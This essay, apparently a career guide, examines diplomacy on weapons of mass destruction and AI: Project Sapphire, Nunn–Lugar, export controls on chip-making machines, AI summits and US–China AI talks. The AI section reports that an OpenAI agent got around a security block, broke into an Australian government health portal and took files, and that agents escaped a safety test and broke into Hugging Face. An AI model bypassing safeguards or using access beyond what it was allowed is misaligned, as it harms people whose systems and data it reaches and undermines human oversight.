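In 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the country's north-east, to help Iran and the United States reach a deal. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* describes how the United States secretly flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of the same plant in 1994, enough for roughly 24 bombs. Embassy staff, defence officials and technicians arranged this without a treaty. In much nonproliferation work, diplomats similarly learn where dangerous material is, get permission to secure or remove it, and persuade governments not to sell the means of making more.

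### Project Sapphire

The plant had made fuel for a secret class of Soviet submarines, and the uranium was left over when that project ended. After the Soviet Union broke up, the plant lost most of its orders, its workers went unpaid for months, and officials in Moscow lost track of the uranium.

In 1993 Andy Weber was a 33-year-old first secretary at the American embassy in Almaty, Kazakhstan, when his car mechanic, Slava, asked if he wanted to buy some uranium. Swindlers were offering nuclear material all over the former Soviet Union, often with a sample of less than a gram, but Weber said he would like to know more. Slava introduced him to Vitaly Mette, the director of the plant that held the uranium. Weber spent months winning Mette's trust over dinners, vodka and a hunting trip, as he recalls in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium*. He needed to know how enriched the uranium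 was, because the plant also made ordinary reactor fuel. In December an intermediary took Weber for a walk in a courtyard and handed him a slip of paper that gave the amount as 600 kilograms and the enrichment as 90 per cent.

Weber believed the note, but many people in Washington suspected a scam. His cable got no response for about a month, according to a Washington Post article by David Hoffman, which NewEurasia reposted as *Half a Ton of Uranium -- and a Long Flight*. The matter then came up as an afterthought at a White House meeting in January 1994. Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defence, volunteered to take charge and told an aide, Jeffrey Starr, to assemble a team and get the uranium out. Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, explains the delay more charitably, saying that officials were busy with Ukraine and North Korea and had never dealt with anything like this.

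Weber and his ambassador, William Courtney, wanted to turn what looked like a black-market offer into a deal between governments. They met President Nursultan Nazarbayev privately when he visited Washington in February, and he agreed to let an American expert inspect the plant. In March Weber and Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, found the uranium in steel buckets, spaced apart to prevent a chain reaction. An antique padlock and one guard with a pistol protected it. Gift's tests confirmed the enrichment, and Courtney's cable about the padlock alarmed officials in Washington.

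Even so, the Energy Department objected that buying the uranium would create a market for such material. Weber replied that if people were selling it, they should come to the United States first. *Operation Sapphire* (Allegar, 2020) includes an oral history from Janet Bogue, another diplomat at the embassy. She said that on visits to Washington, she and her colleagues would bring out a map and point to Iran, Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. They also warned officials how bad it would look in The Washington Post if uranium the officials had refused ended up in the wrong hands.

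*U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, in the Manassas Journal Messenger, describes several practical disputes that officials then had to settle. The law that funded work on Soviet weapons did not specifically allow the Pentagon to buy nuclear material and bring it to the United States. An environmental assessment had to be public, so Starr's team left out the amount and chemistry of the uranium. The energy secretary also briefed the candidates in Tennessee's ongoing election campaign in confidence, and none of them leaked the information.

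The team also disagreed about whether to consult Russia, which might claim the uranium. Vice President Al Gore wrote to the Russian prime minister to inform him of the plan, without asking permission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995). A junior Russian official had asked for a share of the money, but President Boris Yeltsin told Nazarbayev that Russia would not interfere.

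President Clinton approved the operation on 7 October 1994, ten months after Weber received the note. A team of 31 worked twelve-hour days, six days a week, to repack 1,032 containers into 448 shipping drums. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* praises the technicians' skill but criticizes some of them for discussing classified details in their hotel, where foreigners could hear. Cargo planes carried the uranium to the United States on 20 and 21 November, refuelling in the air. American plants later diluted it into reactor fuel.

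Kazakhstan asked Washington to keep the price of the uranium secret, so it is unclear what Kazakhstan received. Hoffman's figure is about $27 million. Time's *Sapphire's Hot Glow* reported about $100 million in cash and other help. Starr said that Kazakhstan got the market price plus a $20 million aid package. Serious talks on the package began only after the uranium had left, according to Starr, which means Kazakhstan gave up its main leverage before it knew the full price.

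### How much depended on Weber

In Kassenova's account, Kazakhstan's leaders had already decided to offer the uranium to the United States and deliberately chose an informal approach. They were preparing to join the NPT, which would bring international inspectors to the plant. Mette later said Nazarbayev had initiated the project, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. Bogue's account instead begins with Kazakhstan's science minister telling one of her colleagues about the uranium after a day's skiing. Both accounts could be true if the government tried more than one route.

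According to Kassenova, Mette met Courtney on the same day he first met Weber, so the offer would probably have reached the embassy some other way if Weber had ignored his mechanic. The Americans could not have removed the uranium without Nazarbayev's consent. Carter and Starr forced the agencies to act, and the Oak Ridge team had skills that no diplomat had. Existing American aid programmes also gave officials a reason to be in Kazakhstan and paid for part of the work.

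Weber probably helped by making the offer credible sooner. Mette trusted him enough to reveal the enrichment level, and Weber risked his reputation by vouching for the offer. A more cautious officer might have dismissed the offer as another scam, leaving the uranium behind its padlock for longer.

We don't know how dangerous a longer delay would have been. Courtney, Koch and Starr write in *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire* that Iranians had visited the plant looking for beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, and that Kazakhstan refused to sell it. Weber and Gift also saw crates labelled for Iran. This shows that Iran was seeking materials from the plant that held the uranium, but there is no confirmed evidence that it tried to buy the uranium itself.

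A later case is better evidence that Weber himself made a difference. Iran was seeking pathogens and expertise from Vector, a Siberian institute that held smallpox virus. The usual American response would have been a formal complaint to Moscow, but the Russian government was encouraging the contacts. So Weber went to Vector's director, Lev Sandakhchiev, whom he already knew, and offered about $3 million for joint research and better security if Vector ended its dealings with Iran. Sandakhchiev agreed, and American intelligence later confirmed that he had kept his word. A diplomat who had only complained to Moscow would probably have achieved nothing, though this is Weber's own account.

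When Weber's team described this success to a commission on weapons of mass destruction, Dave McCurdy, a former congressman, said that the government could not institutionalise such work because it depended on entrepreneurial people. If he was right, the third premise is more plausible here than in most embassy jobs, because a service that cannot train officers to do this work has no assurance that the next one will do it.

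### The Nunn–Lugar programme

A 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, funded much of this work. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn–Lugar, the US Defense Department paid former Soviet states to secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In late 1994 an American intelligence committee concluded that no site in the former Soviet Union storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium met Western security standards.

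Lugar counted 537 land-based intercontinental missiles, 496 submarine missiles and 128 bombers that the programme put out of action, according to a participant's account published by the National Security Archive. The programme also helped remove 1,400 warheads from Kazakhstan, and paid the staff of the world's largest anthrax factory, in the Kazakh town of Stepnogorsk, to dismantle it. Weber said in *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) that the factory could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in about eight months.

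Diplomats had to get permission for American contractors to work at some of the most secret places in the world. Weber thinks the programme succeeded because Americans dealt directly with the engineers and guards at each site and left relatively little to foreign ministries. The American, Kazakh and Russian governments had to cooperate at Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet test site where nuclear experiments had left plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Kazakhstan owned the land but needed Russia's help to find the material. Work began in 1999, and the three presidents kept it secret until 2012, according to the Stanley Center (2023).

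Some obstacles had little to do with weapons. Ukraine had to house officers who left the missile forces, but it could not afford to build the homes. American officials obtained a design for prefabricated houses and converted a Ukrainian arms factory to make them.

Liability was a harder problem. The umbrella agreement that the United States and Russia signed in 1992 protected the American government from claims over accidents during the work. This mattered because few contractors would handle rocket fuel or plutonium if one mistake could bankrupt them. Russian officials disliked paying for someone else's mistake. The Arms Control Association reported that the dispute eventually stopped the US Energy Department from starting new projects under two other agreements, one on plutonium and one on closing weapons factories.

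In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the umbrella agreement. *Reducing Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2012), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains the liability terms, and a later article from the center adds that many Russian officials found it embarrassing to depend on foreign help. When the agreement expired in June 2013, the two governments moved some of the work, including nuclear security, under a different treaty. Russia took over dismantling its missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. In late 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia told American officials that it would refuse most of the remaining help with nuclear security.

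The missile count overstates what the programme achieved, because arms control treaties already required many of the cuts and Russia would have scrapped some old missiles anyway. The security work probably made more difference. By 2008, more than 70 per cent of the former Soviet buildings that held weapons-usable material had better protection. No government or terrorist group is known to have built a bomb from stolen Soviet material, though this may be partly because there were fewer buyers than Washington feared.

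### How export controls work

Export controls are meant to stop governments and non-state groups from buying what they need to make weapons. Four groups of supplier countries coordinate most of these controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and many civilian technologies with military uses. The groups' rules are not legally binding, and all four groups decide by consensus.

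Suppose a company wants to export high-strength carbon fibre, which can be used in bicycles or uranium centrifuges. Its government has put the fibre on its national control list because the supplier group has put it on the shared list, so the company needs a licence. Officials check who the buyer is and how it says it will use the fibre. If they refuse the licence, they notify the group's other members, so that officials elsewhere can recognise the buyer when it tries another company.

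If one member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Australia Group has refused a sale, another member should consult it before approving essentially the same sale. But Wassenaar members can approve the sale and, for the more sensitive items, tell the others afterwards.

The system is weak because a buyer needs only one seller. If companies in five countries make a machine and four governments refuse to license its sale, the buyer can still get it from the fifth, and the other four countries lose the business. Each refusal also makes the sale more profitable for the remaining sellers. For example, China has built reactors in Pakistan, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules bar most such sales to countries without full international inspections. China maintains that a deal it made before joining the group covers the reactors.

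Controls therefore work best when very few countries can make something. Diplomats then need to persuade only two or three governments, though each has a lot to lose.

### The campaign over chip-making machines

Advanced computer chips are useful for weapons, surveillance and AI, and China cannot yet make the best ones in quantity. Chipmakers use light to print tiny patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print the finest patterns. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the next best kind, immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. American and Japanese companies dominate the market for equipment used in several other steps. The United States could therefore cut off most of China's supply of chipmaking equipment if it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate.

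| Period | What the United States did | What the Netherlands and Japan did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Pressed the Dutch to stop ASML's first EUV sale to China | The Dutch did not renew ASML's export licence |
| October 2022 | Restricted its own companies' sales and asked both allies to follow | Neither followed at once |
| January 2023 | Hosted talks in Washington | Both agreed in principle, without publishing a text |
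| July–September 2023 | | Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch for newer immersion machines |
| October 2023–September 2024 | Extended its rules to two older ASML models and pressed for limits on servicing | The Dutch revoked some of ASML's licences, then took over licensing of the older models |
| December 2024 | Widened its controls on foreign-made equipment but exempted both allies | The Dutch added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025 |

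The allies negotiated outside the Wassenaar Arrangement because Russia is a member and could have blocked any addition to the list.

American companies wanted matching rules abroad so that foreign rivals could not take the sales they had given up. The Dutch government shared some of Washington's security concerns, but China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The government also wanted to decide on Dutch exports itself. It regained that control over the older machines by taking over their licensing, even though the result was another restriction. Japan had similar commercial interests and also worried that China might cut off minerals Japanese carmakers needed. Neither government named China in its rules.

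The United States could also threaten to impose controls itself, because it claims the right to control some foreign products that contain American technology, as ASML's machines do. The December 2024 exemption was valuable only because the alternative was direct American control. The Dutch and Japanese concessions are therefore evidence of American leverage as well as good diplomacy, and people outside the talks can't easily tell how much each contributed.

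Governments revise these rules often. At the end of 2025, ASML had never delivered an EUV machine to China, and it needed a Dutch licence to sell immersion machines there. Chinese companies could still buy a lot of less advanced equipment. They spent $38 billion with the five largest equipment makers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to a 2025 report by a select committee of the US House of Representatives. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China one of its more powerful AI chips, the H200. That made it harder for American diplomats to ask allies to give up sales for the sake of security.

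### Whether controls backfire

The most common objection is that controls speed up domestic production in the target country. Before 2022, Chinese chipmakers generally preferred foreign machines because they were better. Now they have a strong reason to buy Chinese machines and help the manufacturers improve, because a foreign supplier may be cut off at any time. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip that a Chinese company had made without EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

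Supporters of the controls reply that China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since at least 2014, so it would have tried to replace foreign machines anyway. This is true, but it doesn't show that China would have tried as hard. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have delayed China by years at the most advanced level, but have also given Chinese equipment makers more customers. Whether the delay is worth that depends on how governments use it. For someone worried about AI, it is most valuable if it leaves time for safety work or an agreement, and much less valuable if each side uses it only to race.

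Controls can also damage relations that governments need for other agreements. China has retaliated, starting in August 2023 by requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. But American and Chinese officials still held their first formal talks on AI risks in May 2024. When China suspended nuclear arms control talks two months later, it blamed American weapons sales to Taiwan.

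Evidence of this drawback is clearer in the biological weapons talks in Geneva. Some developing countries see the Australia Group as a club of rich states that denies them useful technology, which adds to the dispute there over refused exports. A diplomat who works on export controls may therefore make it harder to buy dangerous technology but also harder to agree on a treaty covering the same danger. Governments can defend the controls more easily when they explain their refusals and help buyers with legitimate needs, as the United States did when it offered Vector paid research to replace the lab's contacts with Iran.

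## Diplomacy on artificial intelligence

Export controls have produced the clearest results in AI diplomacy so far, but they work by keeping the technology from a rival. Since 2023 governments have also tried to agree with their rivals on how to develop and use AI. They have written many declarations and one treaty, but none restricts how powerful an AI system the United States or China may build.

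### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, was collecting Australian medical data when it ran into a security block. It found a way into a government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for Chinese state television (陈, 2026). A diplomat may promise to warn another country about AI accidents that only a company knows about, whereas Cold War governments owned the missiles they negotiated about and knew more about them than anyone else.

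AI models are also easy to copy. A missile can be in only one place, which is why New START could give each one an identifier and let inspectors look for it. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a model with a trillion of them, at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. A government that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that no copy remained.

Civilian and military uses of AI overlap even more than they do in biology. The same data centre can serve schoolchildren and intelligence analysts at the same time, and a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them or criminals exploit them.

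The technology also changes faster than diplomats usually work. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their officials were planning a protocol to stop non-state groups from exploiting powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a safety test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By September, the two governments were discussing how to warn each other about AI incidents. Their agenda had changed in four months, about half the time Ambassador Tóth spent consulting delegations before he released his text on biological weapons.

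### What inspectors could check

Companies train the most capable models on huge numbers of specialised chips, which can't be copied like files. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the other equipment, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts. Its cooling plant and power lines are easy to see in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts, and someone could hide it in an ordinary warehouse. An agreement could therefore cover the largest sites much more reliably than small ones.

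Very few companies make the best chips, so governments could register each chip at the factory and inspectors could count them at a data centre. A chip could also help prove where it is by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near that computer. Nvidia has built optional location software for data-centre owners, mainly in response to worries about smuggling.

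It is much harder to check what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking training runs:

1. While the company trains a model, the chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of its current state, so the company cannot invent a different history later.
2. The company keeps copies of the half-trained model and a record of the data it used.
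3. Inspectors pick short stretches of the training at random and repeat them on a computer they trust.
4. If the results don't match the records, the company has lied about what it was doing.

If a company falsified 5 per cent of the stretches and inspectors repeated 60 stretches chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false stretch would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. This would take little work, but inspectors can only sample from chips they know about.

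The method also runs into the problem Coe and Vaynman described, because anyone who repeats the training sees the model and the data. Researchers have suggested doing the check on a sealed computer that reports only whether the records match. This is the same idea as the INF Treaty's missile sensor. But American and Chinese engineers would both have to trust the computer, and each side would suspect the other of tampering with it.

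Satellite monitoring and chip counts would be ready soonest, and location checks are at an early stage. Checks on what the chips compute are still mostly research, and no arms control agreement has relied on them. They would also do little about a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### What the AI summits produced

The host government usually leads the drafting at an AI summit, and all the results so far are political declarations.

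| Summit | Main drafters | What participants promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU would work together to identify AI risks, including "catastrophic" harm | Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Ten countries and the EU would cooperate on safety, and 16 companies would publish safety policies | Many of the companies published policies, but China did not sign a wider statement by ministers |
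| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | About 60 countries would promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Nearly 90 countries and organisations would cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI | The United States, China and Britain all signed |

Getting the United States and China to sign the same text at Bletchley was an achievement, and the scientific report gave governments a common set of facts to debate. But the later summits focused increasingly on investment and access. In Paris, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, while Britain complained that the summit's statement was too vague on global governance and national security. Neither country signed it. Both signed the New Delhi declaration, partly because it committed them to very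 little.

In Seoul, the companies made more specific promises than the governments did. Each company said it would define what level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Diplomats gave the companies a deadline and an audience. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies of this kind in 2023, and each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Downs and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the companies were mostly promising what the leading ones already did.

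### Declarations on military AI

The US State Department wrote a political declaration on military AI in 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to review new systems under the laws of war, test them, put senior officials in charge of the most serious uses, and be able to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of meetings called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, and neither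 the United States nor China did.

REAIM has therefore lost the two countries whose military AI matters most. This may be because the texts became more specific, though the change of government in Washington probably explains a lot of it. The meetings still help smaller countries write their own policies, but this does little to prevent a great-power war. Talks on autonomous weapons continue separately in Geneva.

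### One treaty and two UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the only treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. A committee led by the Swiss official Thomas Schneider drafted it, and the United States, Canada and Japan took part as non-members. Countries that join must make sure that AI systems remain consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use, and must give people a way to challenge harmful decisions.

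The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. It needs five ratifications to enter into force. To get agreement, the drafters left out national defence and let governments exempt activities that protect national security. Each government can also choose how to deal with risks from private companies. The treaty is binding and covers harms such as discrimination by a welfare office's software, but it doesn't cover military uses of AI. It also sets no limit on how powerful a model a company may train.

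In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who write an annual summary of the evidence but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

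In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US government rejects a UN role in governing AI. The panel can still be useful without American support, as scientific reports on the climate have been, because a small foreign ministry cannot easily judge AI companies' claims. But the panel's reports do not commit governments to anything.

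### How one sentence on nuclear weapons came about

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Each government then published a statement saying that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time they had said so together.

American officials had been working on this sentence for more than two years. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told other NPT members that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The State Department put the promise in the first version of its declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but removed it from the revised version that November. That month Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed only to start government talks on AI.

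On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match a promise by the United States, Britain and France that humans, not AI, would make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Twelve days later American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI, in Geneva, but issued no joint statement. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July, but Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, still discussed AI with Chinese leaders in Beijing in August. Three months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

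China probably hesitated because it disliked being drawn into nuclear talks with a country that had many more warheads. Agreeing to the sentence required little change, since Chinese leaders already kept tight control of their weapons. Biden had two months left in office and wanted a result. As in the INF talks, American officials could draft the wording and keep proposing it, but only the leaders could commit their countries to it.

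The Lima sentence covers less than the 2022 promise because it applies only to "the decision". For example, software could combine radar and satellite data, estimate that an attack is 90 per cent likely and recommend a response. A president could have six minutes to approve it, after which other software would send out the order. A human would have controlled the decision, but may have done little more than accept the software's recommendation.

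Something similar happened at sea in 2026, according to a CNN report that 陈 describes. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely and found that AI had helped write the analyst's report. A person would still have given the order to board, but based on the chatbot's error. An officer responding to a nuclear warning might not have time to check.

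The sentence does not bind Russia, and it also leaves open whether a leader could authorise an automatic response in advance, how much time a person must have to think, and whether autonomous weapons may attack the other side's nuclear forces.

A version that the two governments could verify would need to name something an inspector can see. For example, they might agree on this invented rule:

> No order to launch a nuclear weapon is valid until two officers have each confirmed it by hand, on equipment that no other computer can operate.

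Inspectors could check whether the equipment exists and what is connected to it. But they would also learn how the president communicates with the nuclear forces, which an enemy would need to know to cut that link. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, even a little access would reveal too much. The two sides could show each other a replica, but inspectors would have no proof that the real equipment matched it. Each could also give the other a digital fingerprint of its launch software and later show that the software had not changed. The fingerprint would not reveal what the software does or prove that it was in use.

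Even this rule would cover only the order, not the warning that led to it. Checking the warning would mean opening intelligence systems to a rival, which no government is likely to accept. The realistic next step is for officers to explain their procedures to each other and agree on what "human control" means. This could reveal misunderstandings before a crisis, though it would not be verification. The United States has been unwilling to go further at the United Nations. In late 2025, more than 110 countries supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

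### Scientists and former officials

People who no longer speak for a government can discuss ideas that serving diplomats have no instructions to raise. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such talks on AI and security since 2019, led at first by the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. In 2023 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. A group of leading computer scientists, including Bengio and China's Andrew Yao, has held several International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

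There is little public evidence that these meetings changed policy. The Brookings group discussed AI in nuclear command before the Lima meeting, so it may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing. But the American government had published its own version by 2022, so the idea need not have come from the group. No agreement between the two governments includes the scientists' red lines.

The Cold War offers a better-documented case. In the 1960s, at the unofficial Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. Historians have traced how some of those Soviet scientists took the argument to their leaders before the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This took years and worked because the Soviet scientists had access to people in power. Chinese participants in AI dialogues today probably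 need similar access to have influence, so who attends matters more than what the final statement contains.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on another Brookings discussion in October 2026. By then, there were official talks for the experts to advise on.

### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China are holding official talks on AI at a much higher level than in 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the US side, and his counterpart is Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. When they met in New York on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The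 negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) described the memorandum as a step towards preventing escalation, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

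The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House claimed that both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement has almost the same wording as the American one but keeps "AI", according to a comparison in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also used "AI". The difference is a reason to be cautious about any agreement that only one side has described, even though the name itself hardly matters.

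The incident channel has a less clear purpose than the hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some people compare it. The hotline opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and each leader would know when a nuclear crisis had begun. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which AI incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. A stolen model, a cyberattack by a runaway agent and a false alarm in a military system would each require different information from different people.

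It is also unclear whether the channel is working. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd told Chinese state television in early October that he understood it was already running. But Brown (2026) reported at about the same time, in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that Washington had yet to propose an emergency system. On 10 November Bessent still hoped to build a warning channel with China and exchange methods for testing models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The two governments have most likely named contacts but not agreed on what to tell them.

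Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The first version would require a person to take part in every strike that software recommends, while under the second, narrower version a president could order a war and leave the choice of targets to machines.

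A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. During the week of the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, so Washington probably intended the narrower promise. Even that promise goes beyond the Lima sentence, which covered only nuclear weapons. AsiaOne does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, so the leaders' meeting may have taken its place. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

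### Whether agreements will limit the risk

People who expect agreements to help usually point to the two countries' shared interests. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. He is right, but both superpowers also built tens of thousands of warheads while trying to avoid that war. A shared fear leads to limits only if each government thinks its own programme adds to the danger, and many officials think the danger comes mainly from the other side's programme.

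Bessent said in May that the United States must keep its lead in AI and that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. In November he announced the new dialogue but warned that the two powers should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Yeshiva World's *“No Illusions”* (2026) reported. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. If Bessent is right about why China wants to talk, a country that is behind will want rules most, and the country in front will have little reason to accept any that slow it down.

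Talks can still be useful to a government that intends to keep racing to develop AI. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued in July that discussing AI safety would help Washington learn more about China's advances and weaknesses. That gives both sides a realistic reason to keep meeting, though either will say less if it thinks the other is there mainly to collect information.

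Others think that most of what matters will be decided by companies, which choose when to release a model, how to test it and whether to connect it to the internet. Companies can make these choices in an afternoon. No diplomat could have stopped the OpenAI agent in Australia. On this view, someone worried about AI would do more good inside a company or a national regulator than in a foreign ministry.

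A country can regulate its own AI companies without a rival's consent. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A 2025 California law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. China requires companies to register many public AI services before offering them. Since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, good laws in those two countries would address much of the danger. But each legislature will worry about putting its own companies at a disadvantage, and diplomats could make strict laws easier to pass by showing that the other country is doing something similar.

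Abiri (2026) proposed roughly this in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese publication Caixin after the Shenzhen meeting. Abiri thinks the Chinese and US governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments could begin by comparing the tests each country requires, without sending inspectors into data centres. Each side would have to trust the other to enforce its own law, so this approach could not support a strict limit on what companies build.

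The incident channel depends even more directly on domestic law. OpenAI didn't notice until August what its agent had done in June, and it took several more weeks to tell Australia. If a company can take that long, a government can't promise to warn a rival within hours. A law requiring companies to look for such incidents and report them quickly would probably improve the channel more than further negotiation over its wording.

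## How much difference one more diplomat makes

Nobody has measured how much difference a diplomat working on weapons or AI makes compared with the person who would likely have had the job instead. A rough estimate is still useful because it shows which guesses the case for this career depends on.

### An estimate from four guesses

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{career impact} = p \times n \times q \times d$$

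Here *p* is the chance of reaching a post that bears on a catastrophic risk, and *n* is the number of years then spent in such posts. *q* is the chance, in each of those years, of an opening, when the governments involved could accept more than one outcome and the diplomat can affect which one they choose. *d* is how much the diplomat changes the odds of a good outcome compared with the likely replacement.

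Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 20 per cent chance of reaching a relevant post and would stay for eight years. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an opening, and when one comes, the person raises the chance of a good outcome from 40 to 42 per cent. The expected number of additional good outcomes is then 0.2 × 8 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0032, or about one for every 310 people with these prospects who become diplomats.

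Nitze's walk in the woods probably doesn't meet this strict definition of an opening, because both governments would have refused the deal no matter who proposed it.

A one-in-310 chance can still matter because the stakes are very large. Suppose the good outcome is a treaty that cuts the chance of a nuclear war by a tenth of a percentage point, and that the war would kill 800 million people. The expected number of lives saved is then 0.0032 × 0.001 × 800 million, or about 2,600. This estimate depends on every guess behind it, including the assumption that such treaties reduce the danger at all.

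The guesses vary a lot between careers. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Career | *p* | *n* | *q* | *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer of a major power | 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Small-state diplomat who may chair a conference | 0.05 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1 in 670 |
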